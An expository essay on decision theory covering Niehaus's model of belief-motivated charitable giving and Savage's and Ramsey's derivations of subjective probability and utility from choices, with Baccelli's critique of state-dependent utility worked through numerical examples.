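The donor's decision is d, and u(d) is how it affects him personally. The true state is θ, and v is how much he likes the beneficiary's situation. The expectation uses the beliefs π̂ that he holds after any feedback. Niehaus lets him choose whichever beliefs suit him, as long as the evidence hasn't ruled them out, so he believes the best state that is still possible, however improbable.

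If Ana simply enjoyed being confident and responded honestly to evidence, she would still fund A. Niehaus's donor would be equally happy with either village, because as far as he knows there might be water under both, and without feedback he can convince himself that he picked the right one.

Niehaus illustrates the danger with a choice between giving a family animals and giving it bednets. Suppose animals are worth 10 to the family with probability 0.01 and otherwise 2, while bednets are worth 6 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 1. The expected values are 2.08 for animals and 5.95 for bednets. If the donor will never learn the outcome, he gives animals and believes they were worth 10. If he knows he will learn the truth, he can't count on keeping that belief, so he gives bednets. A donor who cared only about the family would give bednets either way.

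This makes the model testable. A researcher could offer two groups the same charities and the same evidence, and promise only one group a report afterwards. If the promise changed which charity people chose without changing their view of the charities, their later beliefs must matter to them. If the promise didn't change their choices, they might care about the fact itself, or they might be like the honest Ana, who enjoys confidence in proportion to the evidence.

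The model also predicts what information donors want. After giving, they avoid all feedback, because it can only rule out pleasant beliefs. Before giving, they want to know only what will help them predict later feedback. A donor would like to see an evaluation now if she knows it will be published next year, but would rather not investigate if she knows that no results will ever come out. When feedback is complete, the model makes the same predictions as one in which donors care about outcomes, so the two can differ only when some facts stay at least partly hidden.

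A charity that understands such donors would tell them how badly people need help and say nothing about how well its programmes work. Niehaus thinks this resembles a lot of real fundraising. But someone who feels good only about making a difference would already like to believe that the need is great, so the charity should tell him nothing. More information isn't always better for the beneficiaries either, because it may direct gifts to better causes but may also disillusion donors so that they give less.

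As evidence, Niehaus notes that Americans give about 2 per cent of GDP to charity, but only 3 per cent of donors claim to have researched which alternatives work better. This fits his model, but donors who care about the outcome might also skip the research because they think an evening of it is too much trouble for a $50 gift. He accepts that the effort of learning may be part of the explanation. His assumption that people can believe anything with a non-zero probability is extreme, since few donors could persuade themselves that a one-in-a-million success had happened.

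### Experiments on avoiding information

*Temporal Risk Resolution* reports two experiments in which people chose between lotteries with two possible prizes. The lotteries paid out on a fixed future date, but the uncertainty could be resolved either now or later. The researchers measured attitudes to timing by matching probabilities. For example, someone who is indifferent between a 50 per cent chance resolved later and a 47 per cent chance resolved now would give up three percentage points for early news. Because the prizes and payment date stay fixed, this method measures the value of early news fairly cleanly. But everyone eventually learns the result, so the experiments can't show whether anyone cares about a fact she will never learn.

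Declining a test for Huntington's disease is similarly limited as evidence. The woman in the example wanted very much to be healthy, but she declined the test because it couldn't change which gene she had. Her refusal is evidence that she cares about what she believes, but not that this is all she cares about.

Choices that affect another person come closer to Ana's case. Niehaus cites several laboratory studies in which people preferred not to find out how their actions had affected others. In the best known, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people stay ignorant of another person's payoff and described the results as showing "an illusory preference for fairness". Niehaus also cites a 2017 experiment by Tanushree Jhunjhunwala as support for his model. He describes it as finding that people made less effort to learn beforehand when they expected feedback, but his model predicts the opposite,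 so the description may be mistaken.

Choosing not to learn someone else's payoff doesn't show that a person cares about her own beliefs, since she may care only about her own money and have no reason to look. To distinguish these motives, we have to compare people who can stay ignorant with people who are told. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people give up a dollar when they are told that keeping it would cost a stranger four. In another group, people have to press a button to find out, and only 50 out of 100 press it and give up the dollar. This suggests that about 30 in every 100 would help if they knew but would rather not know. Concern for the stranger's payoff alone can't explain that, because pressing the button is free. The 50 who looked and gave up the dollar are better evidence of such concern, since they could have stayed ignorant and kept the dollar without much guilt, though some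 may have looked in order to think well of themselves.

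## How Savage derives belief and utility from choice

Ana's choice of a well in A doesn't reveal whether she expects water there or is fond of the people of A. An observer could learn more by watching her make many choices in which the same prizes depend on different events. Ramsey and Savage each worked out which choices the observer would need to see.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) identifies two lines of thought that led to Savage, one of which is Ramsey's and de Finetti's definition of a probability as a betting quotient. If Ana would pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the water is under A, her betting quotient for A is 0.6. But the price someone would pay can also reflect how much they need the money. A man with 50 cents who needs a dollar for the last bus home might spend all of it on a ticket with one chance in ten of winning $1. Ramsey dealt with this problem by measuring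 utilities before most probabilities, and Savage by comparing bets that have the same prize.

### Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition

Ramsey had to start with a proposition whose probability he could find without knowing any utilities. He used an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to the agent. The term has nothing special to do with ethics. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is ethically neutral, because they may care what they win on the toss but not which side of the coin faces up.

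Suppose that Ben prefers a bicycle to a radio. One bet gives him the bicycle if the coin lands heads and the radio if it lands tails, and the mirrored bet swaps the prizes. If he is indifferent between the two bets, and b is his belief in heads, then

$$b\,u(\text{bicycle})+(1-b)\,u(\text{radio})=b\,u(\text{radio})+(1-b)\,u(\text{bicycle})$$

which rearranges to

$$(2b-1)\,\bigl(u(\text{bicycle})-u(\text{radio})\bigr)=0$$

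Ben prefers the bicycle, so the second factor isn't zero, and b must be one half. We now know his belief without knowing how much he likes either prize.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows where this derivation uses neutrality. Strictly, the equation should contain the values of combinations such as "bicycle and heads" and "bicycle and tails". We can replace both with the value of a bicycle only if Ben doesn't care about heads. Suppose the bets depend instead on whether the summer is dry. In a dry summer, Ben values the bicycle 3 units more than the radio, and in a wet one only 1 unit more. If he is indifferent between the mirrored bets, then 3b = 1 − b, so his belief in a dry summer is one quarter. An observer who assumed neutrality would report one half. (If Ben merely liked dry summers, and liked them equally with either prize, the extra value would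 be the same in both bets and would cancel.)

Once Ramsey has a neutral proposition with a probability of one half, he can measure utilities. Let the radio have utility 0 and the bicycle utility 1. If Ben is indifferent between a camera for certain and a coin toss between the bicycle and the radio, the camera has utility 0.5. An outcome he ranks equal to a toss between the camera and the bicycle has utility 0.75. Ramsey can keep dividing the scale this way as finely as the available outcomes allow.

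Utilities then give the other probabilities. Take any proposition q, and find an outcome z such that Ben is indifferent between z for certain and a bet that gives him x if q is true and y if it is false. His belief in q is

$$P(q)=\frac{u(z)-u(y)}{u(x)-u(y)}$$

If x is the bicycle, y is the radio and z is the outcome worth 0.75, Ben's belief in q is 0.75. Here q need not be neutral, as long as the descriptions of x and y already include everything about q that he cares about.

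The method therefore needs at least one fact that the agent doesn't care about. A coin toss works for most people, but perhaps not for someone who thinks heads is a good omen. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a new Ramsey-style theorem that doesn't require such facts.

### Savage's seven postulates

Savage begins with a ranking of acts and imposes seven conditions on it.

- P1: For any two acts, Ana prefers one or is indifferent, and her preferences are transitive. If f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
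- P2: Her preference between two acts doesn't depend on what they give her in the states where they give the same outcome.
- P3: Learning that an event has occurred doesn't change her ranking of outcomes, unless the event is null, meaning that she is indifferent to what she receives if it occurs.
- P4: If she would rather stake one prize on event A than on event B, she would rather stake any other prize on A too.
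- P5: She prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
- P6: If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act on any one of them, to any outcome at all, would leave her preference as it was.
- P7: If every outcome that act g could produce is at least as good as act f taken as a whole, then g is at least as good as f. If every such outcome is no better than f, then g is no better than f.

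P2, P3 and P4 are easier to compare in symbols. Let f ≽ g mean that f is at least as good as g, and f ≻ g that Ana prefers f. Let f_B h be the act that gives the same outcomes as f if B occurs and the same outcomes as h if it doesn't. The letters x and y stand for outcomes, or for the constant acts that produce them. P2 is the condition that, for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event B,

$$f_B h\succeq g_B h\iff f_B h'\succeq g_B h'$$

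P3 is the condition that, for every event B that isn't null, all outcomes x and y and every act h,

$$x_B h\succeq y_B h\iff x\succeq y$$

P4 is the condition that, for all events A and B, whenever x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′,

$$x_A y\succeq x_B y\iff x'_A y'\succeq x'_B y'$$

Savage motivates P2 with a businessman considering buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Apart from transitivity, completeness and the rules of logic, Savage knew of no principle for making decisions that people accept so readily.

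People can still find P2 hard to follow. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, discuss Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and betting against red to betting against blue. The first two bets both lose if the ball is yellow, and the other two both win. Under P2, a result that both bets share can't affect the preference between them, so P2 rules out this pair of preferences. No probability fits them either, because the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable.

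### From bets to a ranking of events

To find out which of two events a person thinks more probable, Savage imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white one. We ask him to pick one and promise to pay him a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Because his breakfast no longer depends on the eggs in his hand, their condition is close to what Ramsey called ethically neutral, although Savage doesn't use the term.

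A bet can reveal what Ana believes about a fact she will never learn, as long as the prize goes to somebody else. If she collected it herself, she would learn that she had won. Suppose that a driller will test both sites and give $100 to a school in a third village if he finds water under the site Ana picks. She wants the school to have the money, and she will never hear whether the school received it. If she picks A, she thinks that A is more likely to have the water.

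For some facts, such as the noon temperature at the site of Chicago in the year 1, nobody could settle the bet. An observer can still ask Ana what she would choose if somebody could settle it. Savage distinguished this question from asking her how confident she feels, and thought it was the right method for people who use his theory to check their own decisions for consistency.

A real choice also reveals only part of a person's preferences. Savage gives the example of a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. If we let him choose among all three, he takes the swim. We can't then offer him the shower or the beer to see which he prefers, because he would be choosing what to have in addition to a swim. To get around this, the statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three. We then draw two at random and give him whichever of the two he ranked higher.

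So far the prize has been $100 for a school. Suppose it is instead a hand pump for village B. The pump is worth 3 to Ana if there is water under B, and 1 if there isn't, because the village can sell it for parts. She is still 60 per cent confident that the water is under A.

| | Stake it on A | Stake it on B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for the school (worth 1 wherever the water is) | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
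| Pump for village B | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

She stakes the money on A and the pump on B. Someone who saw only the first choice would conclude that she thinks A more probable, but would conclude the opposite from the second choice alone. *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* defines one event as no more probable than another only if, for every pair of prizes, the person does not prefer the bet on the first event to the bet on the second. By that definition, neither A nor B would be at least as probable as the other. P4 rules out such reversals, so any prize gives the same ranking of events.

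P3 doesn't rule this one out, because Ana prefers a pump to no pump wherever the water is. P3 keeps the order of outcomes the same in every event but doesn't limit how much better one outcome is than another.

The ranking of events also has to behave like a ranking of probabilities. If A is more probable than B, and D can't occur together with either, then "A or D" should be more probable than "B or D". A bet on A and a bet on B both pay nothing if D occurs. If we change both so that they pay the prize when D occurs, they still pay the same as each other in that case, so P2 implies that Ana's preference between them can't change. Savage describes the change as adding the same consolation prize to both bets.

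### From the ranking to numbers

A ranking of a few events doesn't determine their probabilities. If Ana only ranks A above B, her probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. According to lecture notes from MIT, a ranking can even satisfy all the conditions so far and still not match any assignment of probabilities. The notes call the condition that Savage derived from P6 his main innovation.

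This condition concerns fine partitions, which are divisions of the states into many improbable events. Suppose Ana would rather stake a prize on A than on B. She picks a coin and considers every possible sequence of n tosses. If n is large enough, each sequence is so improbable that she would still rather stake the prize on A than on "B or this sequence". The coin needn't be fair, so Savage found this condition easier to accept than de Finetti's assumption that the states can be divided into any number of equally probable events. But Savage's postulate implies de Finetti's assumption.

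If Ana thinks the coin is fair, she considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally probable. Suppose she would rather stake the prize on A than on any 614 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on any 615 of them than on A. Her probability for A is then between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 to 0.6006. More tosses would narrow the range.

Savage's proof uses partitions that are only almost uniform, in the sense that no r of the events are together more probable than any r + 1 of them. For a partition into n such events, let k(A, n) be the largest number of them that together can be no more probable than A. Then

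$$P(A)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{k(A,n)}{n}$$

Savage proves that the limit exists, that it has the mathematical properties of a probability, and that no other probability agrees with the ranking.

P6 requires infinitely many states and rules out infinitely bad outcomes. For example, if Ana prefers one act to another, she must still prefer it after we add a small enough chance of her death to it. Savage thought that people do accept such chances, since they will cross a street to greet a friend.

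### From probability to utility

Savage next proves that Ana must be indifferent between two acts with finitely many possible outcomes if each outcome is as probable under one act as under the other. She doesn't care whether a 0.6 chance of clean water for a village depends on the geology or on a series of coin tosses. We can therefore treat such an act as a lottery and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to measure utility.

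We assign no water a utility of 0 and clean water a utility of 1. To find the utility of brackish water, we look for the probability ρ at which Ana is indifferent between brackish water for certain and a gamble that gives her clean water with probability ρ and no water otherwise. Savage's postulates guarantee that exactly one such ρ exists. If ρ is 0.3, brackish water has a utility of 0.3. Savage thus derives all the probabilities before any utilities, whereas Ramsey needs only one probability to start deriving utilities.

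P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. In 1954, Savage chose not to assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit, because the assumption would be awkward in practical problems. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates already imply it. So a donor who values each additional well as much as the last, no matter how many there are, can't satisfy all seven.

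### What the theorem makes unique

If Ana's preferences satisfy the seven postulates, there are a probability P and a utility u such that, for all acts f and g,

$$f\succeq g\iff \int u(f(s))\,dP(s)\ \ge\ \int u(g(s))\,dP(s)$$

The probability P is unique. The utility u is unique except for its zero and unit, so any other utility that represents the same preferences has the form ρu + σ, where ρ is positive. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, call this theorem the goal and culmination of Savage's project. They note that P is only finitely additive. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities if there are finitely many events, but not necessarily if there are infinitely many.

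P is unique only given the convention Karni objected to, that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose that the only prizes anyone ever offers Ana are pumps for village B, in various numbers, and that ten pumps are worth ten times as much to her as one. Each is still worth 1 if the water is under A and 3 if it is under B. Her choices now satisfy P4, because every prize favours B to the same degree. But an observer who assumes that a pump is worth the same in both states will calculate her probability for A as

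$$\frac{0.6\times 1}{0.6\times 1+0.4\times 3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

This figure predicts all her choices among acts whose prizes are pumps, but she is 60 per cent confident that the water is under A.

Savage himself found cases with this structure when he asked when a person can consider a simplified decision problem, a "small world", apart from everything else in her life. He showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give a different probability from the full problem. He thought there was little danger of being misled in practice, but he couldn't find a usable test and called this "ground for caution". The events he trusted most were the numbers drawn in a lottery, which matter to an ordinary person only through the prizes. These events are much like Ramsey's neutral propositions. Ana's beliefs about water are harder to measure because the water matters to her.

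*Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* points out that a theorem can deliver a unique probability without guaranteeing that this probability measures the agent's confidence. Ramsey came to make a weaker claim for his own probabilities in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript. He stopped treating subjective probability as a matter of psychology and reinterpreted it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

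### Lotteries with known probabilities

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler derivation in 1963. Their acts assign each state a lottery with known probabilities instead of a single outcome. To measure Ana's belief in A, we offer her a prize if A occurs and find the probability π at which she likes a lottery for the same prize equally well. MIT's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* takes π as her probability for A, assuming that π doesn't depend on the prizes used. The method doesn't need infinitely many states, because the lotteries supply a scale of known probabilities. But it still needs a condition like P4, and the pumps cause the same problem. Suppose Ana values a pump at 1 if the water is under A and 3 if it isn't. A pump that she gets only if the water is under A has an expected utility of 0.6. A lottery that gives her the pump with probability π, wherever the water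 is, has an expected utility of 1.8π. She is indifferent when π is one third, although her probability for A is 0.6.

### Measurement and rationality

P3 lets an observer rank outcomes without considering which event has occurred, and P4 lets the observer rank events by likelihood without considering the prize. Without these postulates, each bet could reflect a different mixture of belief and taste. But a person who violates them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

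Savage treated violations of P1 and P3 differently. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. To discuss P3, he imagined someone going on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage left these preferences alone and changed the description of the outcomes. He said that owning a bathing suit isn't really an outcome, and that the real outcomes are things like "a refreshing swim with friends" and sitting on a hot beach with a new racket. Changing the description makes sense if P3 is a condition on how to set up the measurement.

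Savage's defence of P4 sounds more like an appeal to reason. He thought it would be unreasonable for the man with the eggs to switch when the prize falls from a dollar to a penny, unless a penny wasn't worth thinking about. That is convincing for money, but Ana isn't being unreasonable when she stakes the pump on B, where it would do more good. We could again redescribe the outcomes, as "a pump with water under it" and "a pump sold for parts". But the theory would then need a constant act that gives village B a pump with water under it even if the water is under A, and it is doubtful that such an act makes sense.

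In 2020, Lorenz Hartmann proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates. Dropping it therefore doesn't make the theory less demanding, and anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the others as well.

*Role of subjective probability utility in decision making*, which appeared soon after Savage's book, warned that postulates strong enough to guarantee measurement would very rarely be plainly rational as well. Gilboa and colleagues think that the postulates also leave out much of what rationality requires. A person who is certain that smoking is harmless, and never changes his mind, can satisfy them all, and his bets would reveal that belief as accurately as they would reveal a sensible one.

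## When the agent cares which event occurs

Ana stakes the hand pump on village B because it would do more good there, and an observer who didn't know this would misread her beliefs. An observer can make the same mistake when the prize is money, if the event changes what money is worth to the winner. Aumann sent Savage a case of this kind in 1971, and the economist Jacques Drèze later printed Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) as an appendix to one of his essays.

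*Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli 2015) develops the case of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets. The theorist lets him stake various sums on the operation's success or failure and observes which bets he prefers.

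Mr Smith has a definite probability for his wife's survival and maximises expected utility. Nothing he does can affect the operation, which may already be over while he sits betting in the waiting room. The only complication is that his life will be very different if she dies.

His desire for his wife to live doesn't interfere with the measurement if her survival is worth the same to him however much money he has. Its value then cancels out of every comparison between bets, as Ben's liking for dry summers did. For the same reason, his bets can't reveal whether he wants her to live. The measurement goes wrong when her death would change how much extra money is worth to him.

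### Four husbands

Baccelli considers prizes between $0 and $100. If Mrs Smith lives, a prize of $x has a utility of x. If she dies, its utility depends on how Mr Smith reacts, and Baccelli works through four reactions.

Without his wife's support, the cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects and avoid risks. For him, $x has a utility of x if she lives and √x if she dies, and he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose the theorist also draws a ball from an urn, with a 0.2 chance that it is red, so that "she lives and the ball is red" has a probability of 0.1. A $100 prize has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 if staked on this event and 0.5 × √100 = 5 if staked on her death, so he prefers the first bet. For a $9 prize, the expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death. This reversal violates P4, so his bets give no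 consistent ranking of events, and Savage's derivation fails before it reaches numerical probabilities.

The theorist could easily miss this. If she compared only survival with death, Mr Smith would stake every prize above $1 on survival, since x is then greater than √x. She would conclude that he thought survival more probable, and would notice a problem only if she offered a prize of less than $1.

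The cautious husband isn't irrational. De Finetti's betting method worked for people neutral towards risk. Savage's method works for people with any attitude to risk, but each person's attitude must be the same whichever event occurs. As Baccelli points out, a widower can rationally be less bold than he was when his wife was alive.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would devote the rest of his life to prayer and find money a burden. So $x has a utility of x for him if she lives and −x if she dies. He thinks she has a two-thirds chance of living, so a certain $1 has an expected utility of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and he prefers it to nothing. But if he learned that she had died, he would prefer nothing to $1, which violates P3. The example uses unequal chances because, if he thought they were even, every certain sum would have an expected utility of zero, and he would violate P5 by being indifferent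 among all outcomes.

His bets rank events consistently, but no probability could match that ranking. A dollar staked on his wife's death is worth −1/3 to him, while one staked on an impossible event is worth 0. He would rather stake the dollar on the impossible event, so by Savage's definition he considers that event more probable than her death.

The ascetic violates P7 as well as P3, although Baccelli claims that he violates only P3 and concludes that P3 and P4 are logically independent. A bet that pays $100 on survival and $0 otherwise is worth about 66.7 to him, while a certain $100 is worth 33.3 and a certain $0 is worth 0. He therefore prefers the bet to a certain $100 even though neither possible payoff is better than that, which P7 doesn't allow. This fits Hartmann's later proof that P3 follows from the other six postulates.

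If his wife died, nothing would matter to the devastated husband any more, so every sum of money would have the same utility, c. He thinks her chances are even, but he sees no point in a bet that pays only if she dies, since he wouldn't care about the winnings. He satisfies all seven postulates, and someone using Savage's method would conclude that he gives her survival a probability of 1 and her death a probability of 0. His wife would hear that an expert is certain the operation will succeed, and she might agree to it for that reason.

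If his wife dies, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so $x would have a utility of x/2. He thinks she is equally likely to live or die. A bet that pays $100 if she survives is therefore worth 50 to him, one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 25, and a certain $100 is worth 75. As with Ana's pumps, an observer who assumes that $100 is worth the same to him in both cases will calculate the wrong probabilities, here 50/75, or two thirds, for survival and one third for death. The husband too satisfies all seven postulates.

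| Husband | Belief that she lives | Utility of $x if she dies | Savage's postulates | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/2 | √x | Violates P4 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | 2/3 | −x | Violates P3 and P7 | Her death ranks below the impossible |
| Devastated | 1/2 | c, whatever x is | Satisfies all seven | 1 for survival, 0 for death |
| Downhearted | 1/2 | x/2 | Satisfies all seven | 2/3 for survival, 1/3 for death |

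With enough bets, the theorist can discover that her method doesn't work for the cautious or the ascetic husband. For the devastated and the downhearted husbands, she gets a precise but wrong answer, and no further bet will reveal the mistake.

### State-dependent preferences and state-dependent utilities

All four husbands have a state-dependent utility, but this doesn't always produce a state-dependent preference. Suppose the theorist offers a choice between $30 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, either payable only if Mrs Smith dies. The cautious husband compares √30, about 5.5, with an average of 5, and takes the $30. If the same two options were payable only if she lives, he would compare 30 with 50 and choose the toss. His ranking of risks changes with the state, so he has a state-dependent preference.

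The downhearted husband chooses the toss whether his wife lives or dies. If she dies, he compares 15 with 25 instead of 30 with 50, but halving both figures doesn't change which is larger. To detect the halving, the theorist would have to compare how much he values a dollar if she lives with how much he values a dollar if she dies. A bet on her survival makes him trade one dollar for the other, but the terms he accepts also depend on how likely he thinks she is to die.

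The devastated husband is harder to classify. In one sense his preferences change, since he stops caring about money if his wife dies. But someone certain that she would live would be just as indifferent to prizes payable on her death, so the theorist can't tell from the husband's choices that her death would change what he wants.

A theorist can infer from a state-dependent preference that utility varies with the state, but not what the person believes. The cautious husband's bets fit a 0.5 chance of survival, with utilities of x after survival and √x after death. They also fit a 0.9 chance of survival, with utilities of 5x/9 and 5√x, because 0.9 × 5/9 and 0.1 × 5 both equal 0.5.

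### Two kinds of null event

For the devastated husband, his wife's death is a null event, because he is indifferent to what he receives if it occurs. An event can be null for two reasons. Baccelli calls it cognitively null if the agent thinks it impossible, and conatively null if she thinks it possible but expects that nothing she received would matter to her if it occurred ("conative" means having to do with desire).

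If the agent thinks the event impossible, a prize of $x contributes 0 × u(x) to the value of an act, which is 0 for every x. For the devastated husband, a prize of $x paid if his wife dies contributes 0.5 × c, which is also the same for every x. Raising the stakes doesn't distinguish the two cases, because he wouldn't pay a cent for a ticket that pays a million dollars if she dies, and neither would a husband who was certain she would live.

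Savage assigned a probability of zero to every null event. Baccelli gives an example in which this assigns zero to an event the agent believes will happen. You want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you watch how a local expert bets. She believes a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. She therefore has no interest in bets on him, and you conclude she gives him no chance.

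Savage's P5 excludes agents who are indifferent among all outcomes, since their preferences reveal nothing about their beliefs. A similar postulate that no possible event is null would exclude conatively null events, but it would also exclude people who really do give some possible event a probability of zero. And it would contradict Savage's other postulates, which require the agent to be able to divide the states into ever less probable events and imply that every individual state is null.

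If null events are the only problem, Savage's method still gives the correct relative probabilities of the other events. Suppose that the devastated husband gives full recovery a probability of 0.4, partial recovery 0.1 and death 0.5, and that he would value money equally after either kind of recovery. Savage's method gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which correctly makes full recovery four times as probable as partial recovery. But his choices are consistent with any probability of death below 1, so his wife can't learn from them how probable he thinks her death is, which is what she wanted to know.

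### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

The downhearted husband's bets would look the same if he gave his wife a two-thirds chance and valued money equally in both states. This is an instance of a general result. Take finitely many states, and let the agent's probability for state i be pᵢ and her utility for outcomes in that state be uᵢ, which may or may not be the same in every state. For each state, pick any positive number aᵢ. Multiply each probability by its aᵢ, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Divide each state's utility by the same aᵢ:

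$$q_i=\frac{a_i\,p_i}{K},\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)}{a_i},\qquad K=\sum_j a_j\,p_j$$

The expected utility of an act f under the new probabilities and utilities is

$$\sum_i q_i\,w_i(f(s_i))=\sum_i \frac{a_i\,p_i}{K}\cdot\frac{u_i(f(s_i))}{a_i}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i p_i\,u_i(f(s_i))$$

The factors aᵢ cancel, and every act's expected utility is its old value divided by K. Since K is positive and the same for every act, the ranking of acts doesn't change. No set of choices can therefore distinguish the new probabilities and utilities from the old ones.

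For the downhearted husband, let the factor be 1 for survival and 1/2 for death. K is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The new probabilities are 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for survival and 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 for death. The utility of $x is still x if his wife lives, and if she dies it becomes (x/2)/(1/2), which is also x. The value of staking $100 rises from 50 to 66.7 on survival and from 25 to 33.3 on death, so he still prefers to stake it on survival.

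We can get different beliefs by choosing other factors. With 0.02 for survival and 1.98 for death, K is 1 and the probability of survival falls to 1 per cent. The utility of $x becomes 50x if she lives and about 0.25x if she dies. So a man who thought his wife would almost certainly die, and who would value money 198 times as much if she lived, would make the same bets as the downhearted husband. Suitable factors can produce any probabilities, as long as every state that had a positive probability keeps one.

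The problem remains when there are infinitely many states, as Savage's theorem requires. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, point out that the same rescaling works with a positive function of the state in place of the separate factors. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms within Savage's framework for a utility that varies with the event, and the probabilities in their representation aren't unique.

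Wakker and Zank conclude that only the product of probability and utility has any meaning when utility can depend on the state. They prefer to write each product as a single function:

$$V(f)=\sum_i V_i(f(s_i)),\qquad V_i(x)=p_i\,u_i(x)$$

For the downhearted husband, V is x/2 if his wife lives and x/4 if she dies. These two functions predict every bet he will make without separating his belief from his taste. Wakker and Zank extend the formula to infinitely many states by dropping P4, provided the prizes are money and the agent always wants more of it. Their theory therefore covers the cautious husband but not the ascetic. It can also handle learning, since an agent who discovers that some states are ruled out can ignore their terms. Someone who only wants to predict Mr Smith's bets therefore doesn't need his probabilities, but his wife needs them to decide about the operation.

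Ramsey's method has the same problem. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, considers an agent who is indifferent between two mirrored bets on an event, whatever the two prizes are. Suppose this is how Ben feels about heads. Ramsey would give heads a probability of one half. But Ben's choices also fit a probability of one third, if every prize is worth twice as much to him when the coin lands heads. For prizes x and y, the bet that pays x on heads is then worth

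$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,u(x)+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,u(y)=\tfrac{1}{3}\,\bigl(u(x)+u(y)\bigr)$$

Ben is still indifferent when x and y are swapped, so an observer can't use these choices to check that heads is ethically neutral for him. We have good reason to think a coin toss doesn't change what a bicycle is worth to most people, but that reason comes from our general knowledge of people and coins.

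### What Savage's theorem makes unique

Savage is right that if an agent satisfies his seven postulates, exactly one probability, combined with a utility that depends only on the outcome, represents her preferences. This uniqueness claim doesn't cover representations in which the utility also depends on the state.

The postulates guarantee only that we can describe the agent as if her utility were the same in every state, not that it is the same. P3 and P4 restrict only her preferences, and the downhearted husband satisfies both even though money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died. Karni objected to the convention of treating utility as the same in every state.

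Without the convention, according to Baccelli, all we can safely conclude about the agent's beliefs is that she gives positive probability to every event that isn't null. We can't conclude that she thinks one event more probable than another unless one includes the other. Her preferences don't reveal much about her tastes either. Someone who concludes that the downhearted husband gives his wife a two-thirds chance also concludes, just as wrongly, that he would enjoy money as much without her.

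The convention can be easier to defend when the agent will never learn the fact. The four husbands value money differently because they will know whether their wives have died. Ana will never learn where the water is, so its location can't change how much she enjoys anything. It can still change how much good a prize does, as it does with the pump. But $100 for a school in a third village does the same good wherever the water is, so we can be fairly confident that this prize has the same utility for her in both states, and that we can infer her real beliefs from her bets with it. That confidence depends on what we know about Ana and the school, because her bets would look the same if we were wrong.

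### The argument from simplicity

If many combinations of belief and utility fit an agent's choices equally well, one could pick the simplest, and a utility that is the same in every state looks simpler than one that varies. Defenders of this convention can add that it predicts her behaviour as well as any alternative. Baccelli accepts that it usually does, but considers this irrelevant when the aim is to find out what she believes.

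Baccelli has two replies to the argument from simplicity. He thinks simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that is central to a theory but only roughly true. Some theorists defend a basic condition of expected utility theory on this ground, even though the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 violate it. But no choice could show that the downhearted husband's utility is even approximately the same in both states, so Baccelli calls the assumption "a metaphysical commitment of sorts". He also denies that it is central to economics. Insurance economists routinely let the utility of money depend on a person's health, and only those who want to infer beliefs from bets seem to need a fixed utility.

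The reply about approximation isn't decisive, because people often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. The practice of insurance economists provides a stronger reply. A woman who buys very little insurance against paralysis may think paralysis unlikely, or she may think that money would be of little use to her if she were paralysed. It would be odd to rule out the second explanation just because the first gives a shorter formula.

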